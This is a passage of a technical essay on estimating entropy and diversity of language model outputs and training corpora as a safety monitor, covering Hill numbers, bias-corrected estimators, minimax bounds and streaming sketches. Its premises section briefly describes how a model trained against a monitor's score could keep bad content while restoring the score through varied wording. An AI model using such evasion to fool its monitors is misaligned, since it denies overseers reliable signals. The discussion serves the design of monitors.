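# Measuring the Entropy and Diversity of Training Data and Model Outputs for Safety Monitoring

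## What entropy and diversity mean, and what a monitor needs from them

Entropy and diversity measures are numbers that summarise how spread out a collection is. A forest with many species in similar numbers scores higher than one where a single species makes up nearly every tree. Ecologists, economists and cryptographers have used such measures for decades, and researchers now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from a very large body of text (the training corpus) and produce new text. A monitor could track the diversity of both the corpus and the model's answers for signs of trouble, such as a poisoned corpus or a model whose behaviour has gone wrong.

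Measuring entropy starts with a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The source is the unknown distribution that produces the data, and the sample is the finite set of data observed. Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten times to name a fruit, and gets "apple" seven times and "fig", "mango" and "plum" once each. The source may well also produce "pear", even though it didn't appear in ten tries. For now, we treat the observed frequencies of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the true probabilities. This gives the plug-in estimate of entropy, which is usually too low when the sample is small.

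### Shannon entropy

An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log(1/p), so rare outcomes surprise more. Shannon entropy is the average surprise:

H = Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ)

The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. "Apple" has a surprise of 0.51 bits, and each of the other fruits has 3.32 bits. The entropy is the average of these values, weighted by how often each fruit appears, which is 1.36 bits (0.94 nats). It would be zero if all ten answers were identical, and 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes, if the four fruits were equally frequent.

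Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), interprets entropy as the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify an outcome. Here, the obvious first question is "was it apple?". Identifying one answer at a time takes at least 1.5 questions on average. By asking about long batches of answers together, a questioner can bring the average per answer close to 1.36, but never below it.

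Entropy also adds up across stages of a choice. The fruit example can be split into "apple or not", which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and then "which of the other three", which has an entropy of 1.58 bits but arises only 30% of the time. The total, 0.88 + 0.3 × 1.58, is again 1.36 bits. Apart from the choice of unit, entropy is the only continuous function of the probabilities that has this property and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes.

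### Effective numbers

Entropy is an awkward scale for comparing diversity. Most people would say that sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, but the entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost compares treating entropy as diversity to using a sphere's radius in place of its volume. He instead converts an index such as entropy into an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same value. Since D equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ D bits, the fruit sample, at 1.36 bits, is as varied as a source with 2 to the power 1.36, or 2.56, equally likely answers.

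The same conversion works for other indices. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, tied three common measures (the number of species, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index) into one continuum whose members differ only in how far they count the rarer species. Ecologists call the resulting effective numbers Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

and the formula has limits at q = 1 and q = ∞, where it cannot be used directly.

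| Order | What it reduces to | Value for counts 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the number of distinct outcomes | 4 |
| 1 | the exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.92 |
| ∞ | 1 / (the largest pᵢ) | 1.43 |

At order 0, a single "plum" counts as much as all seven "apple" answers together. Order 1 weighs each outcome exactly by its frequency, which is why Jost thinks biologists would have found it even without information theory. The sum in order 2 is the probability that two answers drawn at random with replacement are the same, which is 0.52 here. Order ∞ depends only on the share of the most common answer, "apple". Every order has what Hill called the doubling property. If half of each fruit's answers were in French and half in English, and we counted the two versions as different, the effective number would double.

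Cryptographers use the base-2 logarithm of the order ∞ value, which they call min-entropy. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as −log₂ of the largest probability. It measures how well an attacker does by always guessing the most likely outcome. An attacker who always guesses "apple" is right 70% of the time, so the min-entropy is 0.51 bits, and 2 to the power 0.51 is the 1.43 in the table. Shannon entropy, at 1.36 bits, would make the answer seem much harder to guess.

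The choice of order can change which of two chatbots ranks as more diverse. A second chatbot that answers "apple" five times and "fig" five times has an effective number of 2 at every order. The first chatbot is more diverse at orders 0 and 1, where its effective numbers are 4 and 2.56, but less diverse at orders 2 and ∞, where they are 1.92 and 1.43. Both rankings are correct, because the first chatbot gives more distinct answers but also repeats its most common answer more often.

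Real collections often do this. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, recommend comparing whole diversity profiles, which plot the Hill number against its order. On a Caribbean reef, ecologists found three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996, yet diversity was two to three effective species higher at every order from 1 upwards. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. An alarm for falling diversity therefore needs its order fixed in advance, because choosing the order afterwards can produce or remove the fall.

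Hill numbers have two limits that matter for text. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), they assume known frequencies and ignore similarity between types. Because they ignore similarity, they rate six species of barnacle as diverse as six very different animals, and they count "apple" and "an apple" as two different answers.

### Three kinds of variety in a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one. The program has a temperature setting. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly, so an operator can change the variety of answers without changing the model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings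 that are close together. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of real data under a model's probabilities. A forecaster who gave each of the four fruits a probability of one quarter would have a cross-entropy of 2 bits on the fruit data. The entropy of that data is 1.36 bits, and no forecaster can have a cross-entropy below it.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in the corpus, which means lowering its cross-entropy on that text. The result is the base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation makes answers that people or another model prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. In practice the stages overlap. For example, reinforcement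 learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of optimising for preferences.

"Diversity" here can mean the variety of the training corpus, of a model's answers to one prompt, or of its answers across prompts. Post-training can narrow a model's answers however broad the corpus was. People confuse the last two meanings more easily because both describe outputs.

Two hypothetical models show the difference. Each gets two questions equally often, one about fruit and one about cities. The first model always answers "apple" to the fruit question and "Paris" to the city question. The second answers "apple" or "Paris" with equal probability, whichever question it gets. The two models' pooled answers look identical, half "apple" and half "Paris", even though the first model never varies its answer to a given question and the second model's answers don't depend on the question at all.

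Jost supplies the bookkeeping, although his subject is species at different sites. The average entropy within sites, plus the entropy that comes from differences between sites, equals the entropy of the pooled collection. After conversion to effective numbers the sum becomes a product:

(variety within prompts) × (variety between prompts) = (pooled variety)

For the first model that is 1 × 2 = 2, and for the second 2 × 1 = 2. The conversion has to come before any comparison by ratio. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. Each site holds half the total diversity, but dividing a site's raw Shannon entropy by the total entropy gives 0.85, which suggests strong overlap even though the sites share no species.

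Studies of post-training have measured different kinds of variety, so "post-training reduces diversity" is too loose a summary of their results. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) groups studies by the kind they measured. Kirk and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of summaries, both for single inputs and across inputs, and found that RLHF helped a model handle unfamiliar inputs but reduced its output diversity. Shypula and colleagues (2025) looked at repeated answers to single programming tasks. Their preference-tuned models varied less in wording and syntax but produced more distinct working programs, mainly because more of the programs were valid. Murthy and colleagues (2025) compared simulated personas.

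### What a monitor consists of

A monitor needs a measurement, a baseline for normal operation, an alarm threshold, a tolerable rate of false alarms, and a response. Security hardware that draws random numbers from physical noise is one working model for monitoring entropy. NIST's *Recommendation* requires this hardware to test itself continuously for a loss of entropy.

One of its approved tests counts repeats. If a source has a min-entropy of H bits per sample, the chance that it produces the same value C times in a row is at most 2^(−H(C−1)). The designer picks an acceptable false-alarm probability and sets C to the smallest number that keeps this bound at or below it. For a source with 2 bits per sample and a false-alarm probability of about one in a million (2^−20), the alarm goes off at the eleventh identical value. For the fruit-naming chatbot, with its 0.51 bits, the same formula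 gives a cutoff of forty apples in a row.

Slow detection is a general weakness of these tests. A test that runs continuously has many chances to raise a false alarm, so NIST recommends false-alarm probabilities between 2^−20 and 2^−40 and accepts that such tests will probably catch only gross failures. In its example, a source assessed at 8 bits per sample drops to 4, and the repetition test needs about a million samples to detect the drop. A second test, meant for subtler losses, counts how often one value recurs in a window of several hundred samples. When a failure persists, the hardware must stop producing output. *Health tests in 90B*, a NIST presentation by Kelsey, lists milder first responses, such as running further tests or shutting down only after too many failures among the last 64.

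Researchers often evaluate detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose low entropy counts as suspicious, two unsafe runs have entropies of 0.5 and 1.4 bits, and three safe runs have entropies of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.1 bits. The unsafe run has the lower entropy in five of the six possible unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If an operator screens a million conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% gives staff about 10,000 false alarms daily.

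### The claim, in four premises

Kelsey describes a health test as a chain in which a failure occurs, the failure changes something observable, the test detects the change, and the device reacts. He stresses that designers must show that the failure will lead to a signal. For a noise source, that link is fairly direct because the failure is itself a loss of entropy. For a language model, the failure is a harmful answer or a corrupted corpus, and any link to entropy needs separate evidence. The claim that entropy or diversity can serve as a safety monitor depends on four premises.

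1. The measure can be estimated within the budget. Ten samples per prompt may be affordable where ten thousand are not, and a corpus can be too large to hold in memory. Successive tokens also depend on one another, so entropy per token means uncertainty given everything before it (the entropy rate), which is harder to estimate than the entropy of separate draws.

2. The measure moves when something unsafe happens. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees this. Hill numbers depend on the probabilities and not on what the outcomes are, so a chatbot that gave one dangerous answer seven times and three other answers once each would have an entropy of 1.36 bits, exactly like the one that named fruit.

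3. The measure does not move as much for harmless reasons. A new temperature setting is enough to shift it, and so is ordinary improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 15 tasks and finds lower diversity after post-training on average. Over the same change, win rates on two summarisation tasks, with a language model as judge, rose from 26–48% to 83–95%. A monitor with the base model as its baseline would have raised the alarm over a better product. Mode collapse, where a model concentrates on far fewer answers than some stated reference does, is a real defect, but a fall in diversity alone does not establish that it is a dangerous one.

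4. The unsafe system does not hide the movement. Hiding need not involve any intent. If developers train a model against the monitor's score, training will favour whatever restores the score, and varied wording around the same bad content might do. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Information Theory and Cryptography*, lists as a research priority the theoretical limits on what models can conceal in their outputs and on what monitoring can detect.

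## Estimating entropy from independent samples

A monitor has to estimate the entropy of a source from a sample. This is easiest when the draws are independent, so that every answer comes from the same distribution regardless of earlier answers. Ten fresh conversations with the fruit-naming chatbot, all at the same temperature, meet that condition. Entropies below are in nats, which keep the formulas short.

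### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The plug-in estimate is biased downwards for every source with more than one outcome, meaning that its average is below the true entropy. In two tosses of a fair coin, for example, the results match half the time, giving an estimate of zero. The other half of the time they differ, giving the correct value of 0.69 nats. The average estimate is 0.35 nats, half the true value. The bias arises because an outcome of probability p contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and the graph of this function bends downwards. When the observed frequency scatters evenly above and below p, the average estimated contribution is therefore lower than the true one.

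Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, work out the size of the bias for one outcome. Scatter shifts the average of a smooth curve by about half its second derivative times the variance of the frequency. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and the variance of a frequency over n independent draws is p(1 − p)/n. Half their product is −(1 − p)/(2n). Summing over k outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1, gives

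bias ≈ −(k − 1)/(2n)

For four fruits and ten draws, that is a shortfall of about 0.15 nats.

The approximation fails when there are more possible outcomes than draws. For example, a chatbot with 100 equally likely answers has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Ten draws can show at most ten different answers, so the plug-in estimate can never exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The approximation gives a shortfall of 4.95 nats, more than the whole entropy. Further terms don't help, since the next one, given by Wu and Yang (2014) in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, adds another 8.3 nats. La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, quote a bound that holds for any sample size: the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/n), which is 2.39 nats here. The shortfall must also be at least 2.30 nats, because the estimate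 can't exceed ln 10, so the true average lies between 2.30 and 2.39 nats.

A monitor that compares entropy estimates with each other still has to account for bias, because the bias does not cancel. If the chatbot goes from 100 equally likely answers to 50, its entropy falls by 0.69 nats, but the average plug-in estimate from ten draws falls only from 2.24 to 2.18.

### Miller-Madow

The simplest repair adds the first-order bias back. Since k is unknown, the Miller-Madow estimator uses the number of distinct outcomes in the sample:

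H_MM = H_plug-in + (distinct outcomes − 1)/(2n)

For the fruit sample this is 0.94 + 3/20 = 1.09 nats.

The correction works well if the sample contains nearly every outcome, and most of them several times. Jiao and colleagues cite a 1969 result that the underlying formula is accurate only for outcomes with probabilities well above 1/n. For the chatbot with 100 equally likely answers, Miller-Madow adds at most 0.45 nats, which raises the highest possible estimate to 2.75 nats. In the worst case, the method needs many more draws than there are outcomes, as does the plug-in. So does the jackknife, which estimates the bias by recomputing the entropy estimate with each draw left out in turn.

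### Good-Turing coverage and the Chao-Shen estimator

Miller-Madow does not account for the probability of fruits missing from the sample. The total probability of such unseen outcomes is the missing mass, and the sample's coverage is one minus the missing mass. In safety monitoring, the unseen outcomes could be harmful behaviours that testers have not yet observed. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by n. "Fig", "mango" and "plum" appeared once each, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10 and the estimated coverage is 0.7.

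The estimate can be justified by removing each of the ten answers in turn and checking whether it appears among the other nine. "Fig", "mango" and "plum" do not, but each "apple" does. The proportion that do not, three in ten, is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after nine draws. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that using it for all ten draws adds a bias of at most 1/n. Chance variation matters more. They cite a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.608/n, so a typical error at ten draws can be around 0.25, which is large compared with an estimate of 0.3.

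The Chao-Shen estimator turns coverage into an entropy in two steps. First it multiplies every observed frequency by the coverage. "Apple" drops from 0.7 to 0.49 and the other fruits from 0.1 to 0.07 each, which leaves 0.3 for whatever the sample missed. Then it divides each outcome's contribution by the chance that such an outcome appears in the sample at all:

H_CS = Σ −p ln p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), with p the reduced frequency

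A fruit with probability 0.07 has a 52% chance of appearing in ten draws, so each one observed counts about twice, to make up for a similarly rare fruit that the sample missed. "Apple" contributes 0.35 nats and each of the others 0.36, for a total of 1.43 nats.

This assumes that the unseen outcomes resemble the rare ones already seen. It also depends heavily on the outcomes seen once. If the single "plum" had been a second "fig", Chao-Shen would have given 1.00 nats instead of 1.43, while the plug-in would have fallen only from 0.94 to 0.80. McCabe and Huang point out that the estimated coverage is 1 when no outcome appears exactly once, which leaves the frequencies unchanged, and zero when every outcome appears exactly once, which leaves the formula without a value. The chatbot with 100 equally likely answers produces ten different answers in ten draws 63% of the time, so the plain formula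 often fails when a correction is most needed.

### Bayesian estimators

A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior, which weights all possible sources by how plausible they are before any data arrive. The usual choice, the Dirichlet prior, requires the number of possible outcomes, k, and a concentration, β, which acts like β imaginary observations of each outcome. As β increases, the prior shifts weight from sources in which a few outcomes dominate to sources in which the outcomes are nearly equally likely. The estimate is the average entropy over all sources, with each source's prior weight multiplied by the probability of the sample under that source. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) gives the formulas and applies the method to music.

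The choice of β can determine the estimate. Suppose the chatbot knows 100 fruits. With β = 1, the prior implies an entropy of about 4.19 nats, and the ten fruit answers lower that only to 4.13, even though seven of them were "apple". With β = 0.01, the prior implies 0.98 nats, and the same ten answers raise it to 1.09. The reported uncertainty is misleading too. According to *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013), the error ranges are narrow because the prior was narrow, not because the data were informative. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) adds that this effect persists at large sample sizes.

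Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek proposed a remedy in *Entropy and inference, revisited*. Their NSB estimator mixes Dirichlet priors that have many different values of β, weighted so that every entropy from 0 to ln k is about equally likely before any data are seen. The weights then shift toward the values of β that fit the data better. For the fruit sample and 100 possible fruits, the estimate is about 1.4 nats.

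NSB still requires the user to specify k. If the user sets k to 4 in the fruit example, the estimate can never exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Later Bayesian work, such as *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026), replaces the Dirichlet prior with one that allows an unlimited number of outcomes.

### What the disagreement means

| Estimator | Fruit sample (nats) | Effective number | What it takes for granted |
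|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.94 | 2.56 | observed frequencies are the true probabilities |
| Miller-Madow | 1.09 | 2.98 | the sample contains nearly every outcome |
| Chao-Shen | 1.43 | 4.19 | unseen outcomes resemble those seen once |
| NSB, k = 100 | about 1.4 | about 4 | the number of possible outcomes is known |

The ten answers can't show which row is right. A chatbot that can name only four fruits could have produced them, and so could one with a long list of fruits that it rarely names. The spread between the rows shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about what the sample missed. With 100 draws split 70, 10, 10 and 10, the first three estimates would have agreed to within 0.02 nats. Computing two or three of the estimates is therefore a useful quick check. The choice of estimator hardly matters if they agree, but the practitioner needs more draws if they don't. In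 either case, the practitioner should report the estimator and the sample size with the result.

Estimators differ more when a quantity combines several entropies. La Torre and colleagues consider a small program that classifies triangles and leaks information about one secret side. Measuring the leak requires adding and subtracting four estimated entropies. From the same 500 samples, the plug-in estimator gives a leak of 0.004 nats and Chao-Shen gives 0.127. An engineer with a threshold of 0.05 nats would pass the program using the plug-in estimator but fail it using Chao-Shen.

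McCabe and Huang tested estimators in simulations, where the true entropy is known, by drawing ten items at a time from 72 artificial distributions with 2 to 50 outcomes. When there were no more outcomes than draws, the estimators performed similarly, with typical errors between about 0.25 and 0.4 nats. When there were more outcomes than draws, the errors differed more. For equally likely outcomes, the typical error was 1.39 nats for the plug-in, 0.73 for Chao-Shen, and 0.56 for Chao-Wang-Jost, a related estimator that also uses the number of outcomes seen twice. The paper's own method, SENECA, had the lowest error at 0.49. It solves for a self-consistent value of the missing mass, meaning that a source adjusted for that value would be expected to leave the same amount unseen.

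Inventors' rankings of their own new methods deserve some caution, but there is separate evidence for the older ones. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) found that Chao-Shen clearly beat the plug-in and Miller-Madow when there were fewer samples than outcomes. La Torre and colleagues compared 18 estimators on thousands of random distributions and found that Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost settled soonest, meaning that their error stopped changing much as the sample grew, though it was not necessarily small. With 4,096 possible outcomes, these two needed about 1,000 draws to settle, Miller-Madow about 2,000 and the plug-in about 4,000. NSB had not settled by 16,384 draws.

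I would draw a more sobering lesson from the ten-draw results than from the rankings.

Even the best method was typically wrong by half a nat, a factor of about 1.6 in the effective number. Researchers who sample a language model's answers often draw only about ten. Averaging over many prompts reduces the random part of the error but not the bias, which is a reason to prefer a low-bias estimator even if its variance is higher.

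### Minimax estimators

How far could a cleverer formula go? Theorists judge an estimator by its largest error over all distributions with k outcomes, and call it minimax if no other estimator has a smaller worst case. Acharya, Indyk and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Entropy of Distributions in Constant Space*, summarise the number of draws needed for an error of at most ε, leaving out constant factors:

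plug-in: k/ε + (log k)²/ε²

best possible: k/(ε log k) + (log k)²/ε²

The first term comes from bias. The plug-in estimator's bias of about k/(2n) falls below ε only once n is of order k/ε. The second term comes from variance. The surprise ln(1/p) varies between draws, with variance of order (log k)² at worst, and averaging n draws divides that variance by n. For 100,000 outcomes and an error of 0.1 nats, the first term is 1,000,000 for the plug-in estimator and about 87,000 for the best estimator, while the variance term is about 13,000 for both. These figures are orders of magnitude, so only the ratio of roughly 11.5 between the first terms is very informative.

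Wu and Yang credit Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant with establishing that the number of samples needed scales as k/log k. The Valiants' method starts from the sample's fingerprint, which records how many outcomes appeared once, twice, three times and so on. It then uses linear programming to find a probability distribution whose expected fingerprint is similar to the observed one, and computes the entropy of that distribution.

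Jiao and colleagues and Wu and Yang independently took another route, through polynomials. The average value of any estimator based on n draws is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities, of degree at most n. Entropy contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no estimator of it can be unbiased for every source. The bias is exactly the error made in approximating −p ln p by a polynomial. The hard part of the curve is next to p = 0, where it is infinitely steep. The estimator therefore treats rare and common outcomes differently:

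1. It sorts outcomes by count, with a cutoff of order log n appearances.
2. For the common outcomes, it uses the plug-in with a Miller-Madow type of correction.
3. For the rare ones, it replaces −p ln p by the polynomial that fits best on the short interval near zero, with a degree of order log n. Each power of p has an unbiased estimate, so the only bias left is the misfit of the polynomial.

The short interval and the low degree are both necessary. An earlier attempt to fit one polynomial over the whole range from 0 to 1 reduced the bias but made the variance extremely large. With the range split, the estimator is as accurate with n draws as the plug-in estimator is with about n log n draws.

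Wu and Yang tested their version on four distributions with 100,000 outcomes. They applied a polynomial of degree 18 to every outcome that appeared 18 times or fewer. When the sample size was only 1% to 5% of the number of outcomes, their estimator had much smaller errors than Miller-Madow and did about as well as the Valiants' method. With plentiful data, even the plug-in estimator was accurate. In standard implementations, the memory that the sample-optimal methods need grows almost in proportion to k.

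### Why no method can do better

The proof constructs two kinds of source that have different entropies but produce samples that look alike. An estimator that can't tell the two kinds apart must be wrong about the entropy of at least one.

A first attempt at constructing two sources with different entropies but similar samples would be one source with 100 equally likely answers and another that uses only a random 50 of them, also with equal probability. Their entropies differ by 0.69 nats. The average probability across the 100 answers is 0.01 for both sources, so small samples from each contain a similar number of answers seen once. But the average squared probability is twice as high for the second source, so repeated answers are twice as common, and the two can be told apart with enough draws.

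If two sources also have the same average squared probability, answers seen twice no longer help tell them apart. If they have the same average cube too, answers seen three times don't help either. Each further match removes another way to distinguish the sources but also brings their entropies closer together. Wu and Yang show that when n is below the order of k/log k, matching about log k of these averages can make the samples practically indistinguishable while leaving a fixed gap between the entropies. The size of that gap depends on how badly polynomials approximate the logarithm near zero, which also limits the best estimator, so the two results agree.

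This is a worst-case result, and a user who knows something about the source may need far fewer draws. For example, Jiao and colleagues note that somewhat more than √k draws are enough when the source is known to be uniform over an unknown number of outcomes.

### Counting equal pairs

The order-2 measure avoids much of this difficulty. It depends on Σ pᵢ², the chance that two independent draws are the same, and that is a polynomial, so an unbiased estimate exists. It is simply the share of equal pairs in the sample:

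Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where nᵢ is the count of outcome i

Ten fruit answers make 45 pairs. The 21 matching pairs all come from the seven "apple" answers, so the estimated probability that two answers match is 21/45, or about 0.47. The plug-in estimate is higher, at 0.52, because it also counts each answer as matching itself. The pair-based estimate is unbiased for any sample of at least two draws, and it doesn't require knowing k or estimating the missing mass.

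A monitor can pool small samples because the fraction of matching pairs is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two answers match. Suppose it draws ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and every prompt has 100 equally likely answers. About 450 of the 45,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt will match. If the number of possible answers per prompt halves, about 900 pairs will match, correctly reflecting the doubled probability. The average plug-in entropy would fall by only 0.06 nats, although the true entropy falls by 0.69.

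Converting the share of equal pairs to an effective number loses some of the advantage. The reciprocal of an unbiased estimate is biased, and a sample with no repeats gives infinity. Acharya and colleagues put the number of draws needed to estimate the order-2 entropy, the logarithm of that effective number, at about √k/ε². This is still far fewer than estimating Shannon entropy requires when k is large. A monitor can avoid the conversion by tracking the share of equal pairs directly.

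However, the order-2 measure is nearly insensitive to rare outcomes. Suppose the chatbot still says "apple" 70% of the time, but spreads the other 30% evenly over thirty fruits instead of three. The Shannon effective number doubles, from 2.56 to 5.11, while the order-2 number only rises from 1.92 to 2.03. The order-2 measure also lacks Shannon entropy's property of adding up across the stages of a choice. The order-2 effective number of a source is never higher than the Shannon one, so it still provides a lower bound, but detecting changes among rare answers requires estimating Shannon entropy, which takes more draws.

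## Measuring a corpus too large for memory

A training corpus provides plenty of samples, so the limit on measuring it is usually memory. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora. The largest, an English web crawl called mC4-en, has 2.7 trillion tokens and takes up 14.7 terabytes. Computing the plug-in entropy requires a table with one count for each distinct item. For single tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 types needs only 400 kilobytes at eight bytes per count. But mC4-en contains nearly 2.7 trillion ten-token phrases, and if most of them are distinct, the table takes tens of terabytes. A monitor still needs to measure phrases, because copying every document twice leaves the token frequencies unchanged.

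"The entropy of a corpus" can mean either the empirical entropy, which is the plug-in estimate computed on the whole corpus, or the entropy of the source that produced it. The two can differ greatly. If a corpus has a trillion phrases and no repeats, its empirical entropy is the logarithm of a trillion, 27.6 nats, even if the source could produce new phrases forever. An auditor who wants to know what a model was trained on needs the empirical entropy, for which the bias discussed in the previous section doesn't matter. Predicting how varied the next crawl will be requires the entropy of the source.

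### The entropy of the data that passed by

Streaming algorithms read each item once, update a small summary and discard the item. Much of the work on estimating entropy this way came from network monitoring, where routers handle too many packets to store. Attackers who scan a machine for open ports send traffic to many unusual port numbers, which changes the entropy of the port numbers in the traffic.

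Chakrabarti, Cormode and McGregor, in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Estimating the Entropy of a Stream*, estimate the empirical entropy by sampling. One copy of their estimator works like this:

1. Give each arriving token a random label, and hold on to the token with the smallest label so far. At the end of the stream, every position has had the same chance of being the one held.
2. Count how often the held token appears from that position onwards, including the position itself. If a new token takes over, restart the count at 1.
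3. At the end, turn the count r into the estimate λ(r) − λ(r − 1), where λ(x) = x ln(m/x), λ(0) = 0 and m is the length of the stream.

The final answer is the average over many independent copies. The formula in step 3 is chosen so that most terms cancel when the estimates are added. In the fruit sample, the count is 7 if the algorithm holds the first "apple", 6 if it holds the second, and so on down to 1. Adding the seven estimates cancels everything except λ(7), which is 7 ln(10/7). Dividing by the ten positions gives 0.7 ln(1/0.7), exactly the contribution of "apple" to the entropy. Individual estimates are noisy, ranging from −0.57 nats for the first "apple" to 2.30 for the last, but the average over all ten positions is 0.94 nats, the plug-in value.

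The noise becomes a problem when one token dominates, because the entropy is then small and the estimator computes it as the difference between large positive and negative values. Each copy therefore also stores a backup, the token with the smallest label among those that differ from the first. A separate routine with a few counters finds any token that makes up more than half the stream. The algorithm then computes that token's contribution directly and adds an estimate for the rest from the backups. This case applies to the fruit sample because "apple" makes up 70% of it. Every backup is a fruit that appears once and gives ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the estimate has no noise. The total is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.94 nats.

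The number of copies grows as 1/ε² for a relative error of ε, and only logarithmically with the length of the stream. For a trillion phrases with an empirical entropy of 20 nats, the paper's error bound requires about 170,000 copies to get within 1% of the entropy with 95% probability. These copies fit in roughly 10 megabytes. Chakrabarti and colleagues also prove that any single-pass method needs memory that grows almost as fast as 1/ε² in the worst case.

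The method has a drawback for corpora spread over many machines. In *Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory*, Harvey, Nelson and Onak (2008) point out that it can't produce sketches or handle deletions because of step 2. If one machine holds the phrase with the smallest label, the other machines weren't counting that phrase and have already discarded their data.

### Sketches that machines can merge

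Harvey and colleagues start from the sum Σ pᵢ^α, which existing sketches can estimate well. The quantity

T(α) = (1 − Σ pᵢ^α)/(α − 1)

approaches Shannon entropy as the order α approaches 1. The obvious method is to choose an order very close to 1 and stop there. The trouble is the division. At order 0.99999, an error of one part in a million in the sum becomes an error of 0.1 nats in the entropy. Li (2018), in *On Practical Algorithms for Entropy Estimation and the Improved Sample Complexity*, works out that older sketches would need on the order of 10¹² stored numbers to be accurate enough.

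Harvey and colleagues instead estimate T at several orders that are further from 1, fit a polynomial through the results, and take its value at 1. For the fruit sample, T is 1.03 nats at order 0.9, 1.14 at 0.8 and 1.26 at 0.7. A straight line through the first two points gives 0.93 at order 1, and a parabola through all three gives 0.94, which is correct to two decimals. They choose the orders so that errors in the estimates grow little when the polynomial is extended to 1. For a trillion items and an error of 0.1 nats, nine or ten orders are enough. Memory again grows as about 1/ε², but here ε is an absolute error in the entropy.

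Clifford and Cosma (2009), in *A simple sketching algorithm for entropy estimation over streaming data*, skip the fitting and go directly to order 1. Their sketch is a row of k numbers, all starting at zero. When a token arrives, its identity seeds a random number generator, which produces k numbers, and the algorithm adds these to the row. The same token always produces the same k numbers. At the end, the algorithm divides each total by the length of the stream to get y₁ to y_k, and estimates the entropy as

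−ln(average of e^y)

This works because the random numbers come from a maximally skewed stable distribution. If R is drawn from this distribution, the average of e^(pR) is p^p for any positive p. Each y is the sum of pᵢRᵢ over the distinct tokens, so the average of e^y is the product of the terms pᵢ^pᵢ. The Shannon entropy is minus the logarithm of that product. For the fruit sample, the product is 0.7^0.7 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.1^0.1, or 0.39, so the entropy is −ln 0.39, or 0.94.

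A sketch of 2,200 to 3,500 numbers has an error below 0.1 nats with 95% probability, according to the paper's error bounds. It takes up less than 30 kilobytes, regardless of the type of item. But it requires a lot of computation, since every token updates every number in the sketch, and a trillion tokens would require more than 10¹⁵ random numbers. Li proposes a shorter sketch and reports accurate results with about ten numbers. However, his variance formula gives a typical error of about 0.55 nats at that size, so a monitor looking for small changes would need about 300 numbers.

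Sketches can be merged by addition because each entry is a sum. If a hundred machines each read a hundredth of the corpus with the same seeds, adding up their rows and token counts gives the sketch that one machine would have produced from the whole corpus. An auditor who keeps a sketch of each source can also subtract a suspicious website's sketch from the total and estimate the entropy of the rest without reading the corpus again.

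### The entropy of the source

Estimating the source's entropy with little memory is a different problem, because the algorithm has to overcome the bias of the plug-in as well as the shortage of memory. Acharya and colleagues give an algorithm that uses 20 words of memory, where a word is just large enough to store one symbol and the desired precision. It estimates the surprise, ln(1/p), of one random draw at a time and averages the results:

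1. Draw a symbol and remember it.
2. Count how many times it recurs in the next N draws.
3. Add ln(N/(count + 1)) to a running total and forget the symbol.
4. Repeat for R rounds and divide the total by R.

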